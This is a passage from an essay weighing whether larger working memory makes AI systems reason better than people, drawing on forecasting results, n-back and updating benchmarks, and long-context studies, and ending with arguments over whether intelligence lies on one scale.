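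Rankings do not show how large the winner's lead was, and they depend partly on luck. A system from the startup Preseen came third in the spring cup and finished outside the top five in the summer cup. In Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), a forecaster who works with Preseen says these competitions are more like exhibition matches than strict tests. ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute, is more systematic. In July the institute announced that AI systems had probably matched skilled human forecasters on this benchmark, meaning that the difference between them was too small to distinguish from chance.

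Trading results are more striking but harder to interpret. One of Preseen's developers turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi. People hear about gains like this but not about the traders who lost their money, and some of the profit may come from reacting to news faster than other traders. FutureSearch, whose system came fifth in the cup, had gained 6% on $100,000 since June. These companies also have something to sell. Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future* quotes Preseen's other founder as saying that hedge funds are normally the quickest buyers.

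These systems work similarly to Sotala's proposal. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes asking FutureSearch's system whether the rate of colds in the United States would halve by 2040. Within two minutes it had started three subagents to research parts of the question and read 16 websites. After five minutes it gave a probability of 7%. Other systems combine models from several companies and have them debate the answer. Developers can also test a system on past events by giving it only the information available at the time, then change its instructions and run it again. People can't practise this way on events whose outcomes they already know.

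But these systems' success probably doesn't come from relating more causes at once. The explanation for the 7% listed four obstacles: the biology of the viruses, the project's tight schedule, people's reluctance to use the treatments, and the difficulty of measuring the result. Flack could have written a similar list, though this is only a hint, because an explanation may leave out things that affected the answer. The forecaster at Telling the Future considers the systems' judgment generally worse than people's and attributes their success to speed and breadth. In half an hour they can do research that would take him a week, such as reading Ethiopian election results in Amharic or following Vatican newsletters for news of the Pope's travels.

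So the results support Sotala's claim about several streams of attention better than his claim about larger models. They also don't show how far machines could exceed the best human forecasters. Machines that have just matched the best people could be approaching the limit of what is predictable, or they could go on to forecast much better. A lead over superforecasters as large as the superforecasters' lead over regular teams would suggest that the limit is well above the human level. If the systems stopped improving slightly above the best people despite getting more computing power and better data, that would suggest the limit is close to the human level.

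*Conditional* forecasts would more directly test the ability to relate causes. They estimate how one event would change the chance of another, such as how an election result would affect the risk of a stock market crash. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tried conditional questions about a year earlier, AI systems did significantly worse on them than on ordinary ones. Experts at the institute thought the systems had improved since then but were still behind the best superforecasters, and they were working on a better test.

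## Language models, which can hold a whole book in view

The performance of AI forecasters probably depends more on speed and breadth than on relating many causes at once, so it is an indirect test of what a larger working memory would add. The language models inside them allow a more direct test. A language model writes by repeatedly predicting the next *token* (a word or part of a word), and its context window limits how many earlier tokens it can use.

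*The Cognitive Divergence* (Eliav, 2026) traces the growth of these windows from 512 tokens in 2017 to two million in Grok 4.20, a 2026 model from xAI. At about 1.33 tokens per English word, two million tokens are 1.5 million words, or fifteen 100,000-word books. Someone reading 238 words a minute would need over 100 hours to read them once.

Eliav's preprint, which has not been peer reviewed, also estimates that people now manage only about 1,800 tokens, less than a thousandth of the largest window. The estimate multiplies reading speed by assumed figures for how long office workers stay with a document and how much they reread. The ratio means little because the estimate reflects reading habits more than memory.

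### How a model looks back at earlier text

A model gets access to earlier text through *attention*. In outline, as Gong (2026) explains in *Language Models Share a Readout Bottleneck in Working Memory*, it works like this:

1. The current position gives every earlier position a score.
2. A formula called *softmax* turns the scores into weights that add up to one.
3. The model takes a weighted average of what the earlier positions contain.

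If position *j* has score *sⱼ*, its weight is

e^(*sⱼ*) / Σ e^(*sₖ*)

where the sum covers all positions. Suppose that the one useful position scores 5 points higher than each of *K* others. Its weight is then

1 / (1 + *K*e^(−5))

With a hundred other positions, a useful one that scores 5 points higher than the rest gets about 60% of the weight. With ten thousand, it gets about 1.5%, and nearly all of the average comes from irrelevant text. Its lead would have to grow to 9.6 points to get back to 60%. Models can learn to give larger leads, so long context windows can still be useful, but picking out one item gets harder as the text grows. A model also has many layers of *attention heads*, each head with its own scores, so it can look for several things at once.

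Text in a language model's context window doesn't fade, so the model is a bit like a student in an open-book exam. But working memory does more than keep information available. Adding numbers in your head, for example, also requires updating a subtotal and combining it with what is left to add. Sikarwar and Zhang (2023), in *Decoding the Enigma*, sort ten tests of working memory by whether they mainly require storing items, integrating them, manipulating them or switching between tasks. The small neural networks they trained on all ten reproduced some human patterns, such as better memory for the first and last items in a list, but not others. A system that is excellent at storage may therefore be poor at the other three.

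### The n-back task, from ChatGPT to 2026

Gong, Wan and Wang (2024), in *Working Memory Capacity of ChatGPT*, gave the 2023 version of ChatGPT the n-back task, in which each letter either matches the one *n* steps earlier or doesn't. They used 50 sequences of 24 letters for each *n* from 1 to 3, and measured performance as

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

where z converts a rate into standard deviations. Someone who spots 84% of the matches and wrongly reports a match 16% of the time has a d′ of about 2, and someone who guesses has a d′ of 0.

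ChatGPT's d′ fell to about 1 at 3-back. The researchers had chosen 1 as the cutoff for capacity, so they concluded that ChatGPT had a capacity of about three, similar to people's. The cutoff is arbitrary, and n-back is a poor measure of capacity even in people. GPT-4, the strongest model in the study, did far better, but the researchers did not test it beyond 3-back because of the cost.

The decline is still puzzling, since the earlier letters remain available to a language model. In a 2026 paper, Gong looks for the cause inside 15 open models, the largest with 14 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted in training). Their median d′ fell from 2.57 at 1-back to 0.91 at 4-back and 0.52 at 6-back. Most of the false alarms came from *lures*, letters that match at the wrong distance. In the 2-back sequence R, T, K, R, for example, the last R matches the letter three back instead of two. At 2-back,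 the models typically accepted 79% of lures one step out of place as matches, but only 4% of other non-matches.

The models' errors could have come from attending to the wrong letter, or from attending to the right one while other letters got mixed into the answer. When the models missed a true match, the attention heads that mattered most were attending to the right letter at least 84% of the time. On lures, they usually attended to the lure, as one would expect of heads that search for a matching letter. But the models' internal activity still contained information about how far back the match was. A simple classifier could use that activity to tell lures from matches almost perfectly, while the models' own answers barely distinguished them.

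Gong then changed the models' internal activity directly. Sharpening attention raised d′ by a median of only 0.05. Blurring the identity of every letter except the right one raised it by 0.60 and helped in 42 of 43 comparisons. The largest model's d′ rose from 1.60 to 3.38 at 3-back. This helps identify the problem but doesn't provide a fix, because the experimenter has to know in advance which letter to leave alone.

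These results fit the interference explanation, which Oberauer and colleagues also favour for people. They also count somewhat against step 2 of the argument, which attributes the limit to biology, because a similar limit can evidently arise without neurons. In the same paper, however, a network with only two layers avoids the problem after training on n-back alone. The first layer copies the letter from *n* steps back into the current position, and the second compares the two letters. The network's d′ stayed above 6 up to 6-back, so a machine can learn to avoid interference, at least in a task this simple.

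The leading models no longer show the 2023 limit. Wang, Tomlin and colleagues (2026), in *Simulating Human Memory with Language Models*, gave ten memory tests to 50 people and nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. The models scored close to the maximum on all ten, including n-back. People could repeat an average of 6.88 digits, while every model could repeat twenty. However, the n-back test stopped at 3-back, so the models may still have a limit beyond that.

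### Storing is easier than updating

Repeating a list mainly tests storage. De Langis, Park and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Robust Cognitive Evaluation of LLMs*, found that six open models from 2024 could repeat 50 digits almost perfectly. When the models had to reverse the order, the smaller ones began to fail at 15 to 20 digits, still well beyond the five that people typically manage.

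The same models did badly on tests of control. In one, they had to respond to the middle letter of a string such as BBCBB and ignore its neighbours. When the neighbours called for a different response, the models were right only 40–60% of the time, compared with 93–96% for people. De Langis and colleagues acknowledge that the models may have had trouble finding the middle of the string. In another test, the models had to work out from feedback how to sort cards, and the rule changed without warning. They sorted 27–44% of the cards correctly, while people usually get 70–80%.

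*WMIP* (Hou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested updating in 18 models. In one problem, Leo and Carol each have 15 points and James has 18. Carol gives 2 points to Leo, who then loses 2 and another 3. The model has to say how many points Leo has now, which is 12. In most of the tests, the model had to give the number immediately, without writing out its working.

| Problem | Correct answers |
|---|---|
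| One update | 84.9% |
| Three to seven updates | 31.7% |
| A hundred updates | 0.8% |
| Three to seven updates, with written steps | 88.0% |

The short limit on answer length makes some models look worse than they are. It cut off all of Claude Sonnet 4.5's answers to the longer problems. But most answers to the problems with a hundred updates were complete but wrong. GPT-5.2, the best model, solved 56 of the 60 problems with three to seven updates but only 21 of the 140 with ten or more.

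A careful person could probably do well by keeping three running totals, which is within ordinary capacity, though Hou and colleagues did not test people. A person can take one mental step for each update, while a model that answers immediately has to combine all the updates in a fixed number of layers. If the model writes out its steps, it can look back at each result, much as a person can when working on paper.

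*Unable to Forget* (2025) found that models also get worse at retrieving current information as more outdated information competes with it. Accuracy fell in line with the logarithm of this interference, and telling the models to ignore the old information barely helped. The paper argues that a model's real capacity depends on how well it resists interference, not on the length of its context window. People can partly avoid the problem by discarding old information when new information replaces it.

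Models also differ greatly from one another. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) tested ten models on a spatial task that involves searching boxes for hidden tokens. In the hardest version, Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.79 and GPT-5 scored 0.63, while six of the ten models scored below 0.03.

### What happens as the text gets longer

A model with a million-token window does not use all of it equally well. GPT-4.1 has a window that size, enough for about eight books. *LooGLE v2* (2025), a benchmark of questions about long documents, found that the model's accuracy dropped noticeably beyond 128,000 tokens, which is about 96,000 words, or roughly one book.

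Models can do worse on longer inputs even when they find the right passage. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) tested this by having five models recite the relevant evidence before using it. In one case, a model could still retrieve the evidence from a longer input, but its accuracy was 24.2% lower than with a short one. As a remedy, the paper suggests having the model copy out the evidence it needs, then giving it a new, shorter prompt containing only that evidence and the question.

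Longer inputs may also make models reason less. *Reasoning Shift* (2026) put unrelated text in front of problems and measured how much reasoning the models wrote. A few hundred extra tokens shortened the reasoning of one model, Qwen3.5-27B, by 18%, and longer additions cut it by half. In a closer analysis of 30 mathematics problems, accuracy fell mostly on the medium and hard ones, presumably because easy problems need less reasoning.

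These results concern particular models, and newer ones may cope better. But they are a good reason not to treat the size of a context window as a measure of working memory, and they suggest that a mind can have too much information in view. The remedy, copying out the evidence, separates what is relevant from the rest, as Sotala thought working memory might.

### Above and below the human level

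Outside memory tests, the comparison with people is just as uneven. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) report in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money.

ARC-AGI-3 tests how well a system can work out unfamiliar, game-like environments without instructions. People can solve all of them. When the ARC Prize Foundation released the test in March 2026, the best model scored about 0.5%. In September, the foundation scored GPT-6 Astra at 62.7% with its standard *harness*, the software that connects a model to the test. On the same day, Astra scored 99.9% with another harness, which used features that OpenAI, Astra's developer, designed to manage what is in the context. The foundation treats the lower score as the fair one for comparing models.

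Open-ended research remains harder to judge. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents the questions behind two unpublished research papers. The agents, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, did all the engineering and produced results, but the researchers who wrote the original papers rejected both attempts. Two papers are a very small sample, and these researchers may have preferred their own approach. Still, they knew the subject well, and there was no automatic test like the one that helped AlphaTensor.

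| Task | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating digits | about 7 | at least 50 |
| Persuasion | debate champions | more persuasive than the champions |
| ARC-AGI-3 | can solve every environment | 62.7% on the standard harness |
| Responding to the middle letter | 93–96% correct | 40–60% correct (2024 models) |
| Two research questions | completed by the original authors | results rejected by those authors |

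Only the digits have much to do with storage, and none of these results isolates the effect of a larger memory. A model that wins a debate has also read far more than its opponent and can write an answer in seconds. A company can also run thousands of copies at once and keep the best result. Nobody knows whether the champions would have argued better if they had room for forty chunks but the same knowledge and speed. The failures are equally hard to interpret, since a model may reject a good research idea because of its training rather than because it lost track of something.

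### Changing only the memory

A better experiment would use one model and vary only how much information it can see at once. For example, the model could try to solve a detective puzzle with 40 clues while seeing 4, 12 or all 40 of them at a time. It could swap clues in and out, so none would be permanently out of reach. Its training and the amount of computing it gets would be the same in each version.

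If the model solved many more puzzles with 12 clues in view than with 4, and more still with 40, that would be good evidence that a larger working memory improves reasoning. If the benefit levelled off at 6 clues, the human limit would probably not hold people back much on puzzles like these. Some of the clues would have to affect one another's meaning, because a puzzle that splits into easy steps, like the forecast about Arafat's remains, would hide the benefit.

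A model trained with a long window might do badly when limited to four clues just because it had never worked that way. Researchers could train separate copies with different limits from the start, but this would be expensive. They would also have to keep irrelevant clues from hurting performance. Otherwise, the version with 40 clues could do worse for the same reasons that long inputs cause trouble now.

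Wang and colleagues have already done something similar by giving their models a memory with four slots, the number of chunks Cowan estimated people can hold. Each model read the material, wrote a labelled summary in each slot, then answered using only those summaries. This made scores on digit span, n-back and word recognition much more like people's. It didn't change how closely Claude Opus 4.6 matched people on questions about a 600-word passage, perhaps because four good summaries can hold most of the facts in a passage that short.

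A slot in this experiment isn't quite a human chunk, because a model can write a whole new paragraph in one slot, while a person usually needs practice to treat that much material as a unit. The models also made different mistakes. When people got a list of digits wrong, their answer had the right length 55% of the time, whereas the models with four slots often left off the end. The experiment aimed to imitate human memory, so most of the tests measured recall, though two of them, about routes on a map and recipes for making objects, required some inference. A version with harder problems and 4, 8, 16 or 32 slots would test the argument much more directly.

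The same model, Astra, went from 62.7% to 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 when the software around it managed its context differently. If that was the only important difference, then how a mind uses its memory can greatly affect its performance. But the two versions of that software may have differed in other ways, and managing a context better is not the same as having a larger one.

### Whether there is one level to rise above

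In *The AI Cargo Cult*, the technology writer Kelly (2017) objects to the idea of a level of intelligence above the human. He argues that "smarter than humans" is meaningless because intelligence has many dimensions. A squirrel can remember where it put several thousand acorns, which no person could do, but it is poor at most other things. If intelligence were a single quantity, he writes, we should be able to rank a parrot, a dolphin, an octopus and a gorilla by it, but nobody can do this.

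This is a good objection to graphs that put a mouse, a village idiot and Einstein on one line, but a weaker one to the claim that a machine could be much more capable than people. An athlete who beats another in all ten events of a decathlon is the better decathlete, however the judges weight the events. The weights matter only if each athlete wins some events. Similarly, a machine that was better than people at every important task would be more capable than them, however the tasks were combined into one score.

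Kelly doubts that such a machine is possible, because engineers always have to trade one ability against another. That is true when resources are fixed, but better technology can improve one device in many ways at once. Phones, for example, now take better photographs than early digital cameras and calculate faster than old desktop computers. Kelly also expected most new kinds of artificial mind to be narrow or very unlike ours, but a single language model can now translate, write programs and argue a case.

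He also asks why people could not already have reached the maximum possible intelligence. They clearly have not in arithmetic and chess. His warning about "thinkism", the belief that only a lack of intelligence holds back progress, is more convincing, because many experiments on living cells take months or years.

In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) take a similar view but draw more careful conclusions. They define intelligence much as Legg and Hutter do, and call it more general when it covers a wider range of goals and environments. There are a great many of both and no neutral way to weight them, so whether a model ranks above or below people may depend on which reasonable set of weights is used.

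Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect AI to be a *strange intelligence*, which combines superhuman abilities with mistakes few people would make, sometimes within the same subject. A model that can repeat 50 digits but picks the wrong response to the middle letter of BBCBB fits this description. The term builds on the philosopher Susan Schneider's comparison of such systems to savants, although Chilson and Schwitzgebel note that many autistic people object to that label.

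On their account, a bizarre mistake doesn't show that a system lacks general intelligence, any more than optical illusions show that people lack it. An excellent IQ score doesn't show that a system has broad abilities either, because such scores go along with other abilities in people but may not in other systems. So an enormous context window, or even a perfect score on every memory test, would not be enough to show that a model generally reasons better than people.

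Chilson and Schwitzgebel also think that AI systems with outstanding abilities and odd gaps are much more likely than a machine that beats people at almost everything. They reason that a mind designed so differently from ours will keep having different weaknesses. That accounts for the weaknesses but is no reason to expect them to last. ChatGPT's trouble with 3-back was gone from leading models within three years, and the best score on ARC-AGI-3 rose from almost nothing to well over half in six months. Developers can work on a known weakness until the model is good enough, even if it never does the task the way a human would.

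Their case against a single scale also depends on how closely different abilities are related, because a single scale loses less information when abilities rise and fall together. Hou and colleagues found that models that kept track of points better also tended to do better on a separate test of using software tools. This is only one correlation across 18 models, and it may partly reflect larger models being better at both. But if many such correlations turned out to be strong, a rough overall ranking of models could still be useful, even though it would not measure how far any of them was above a person.
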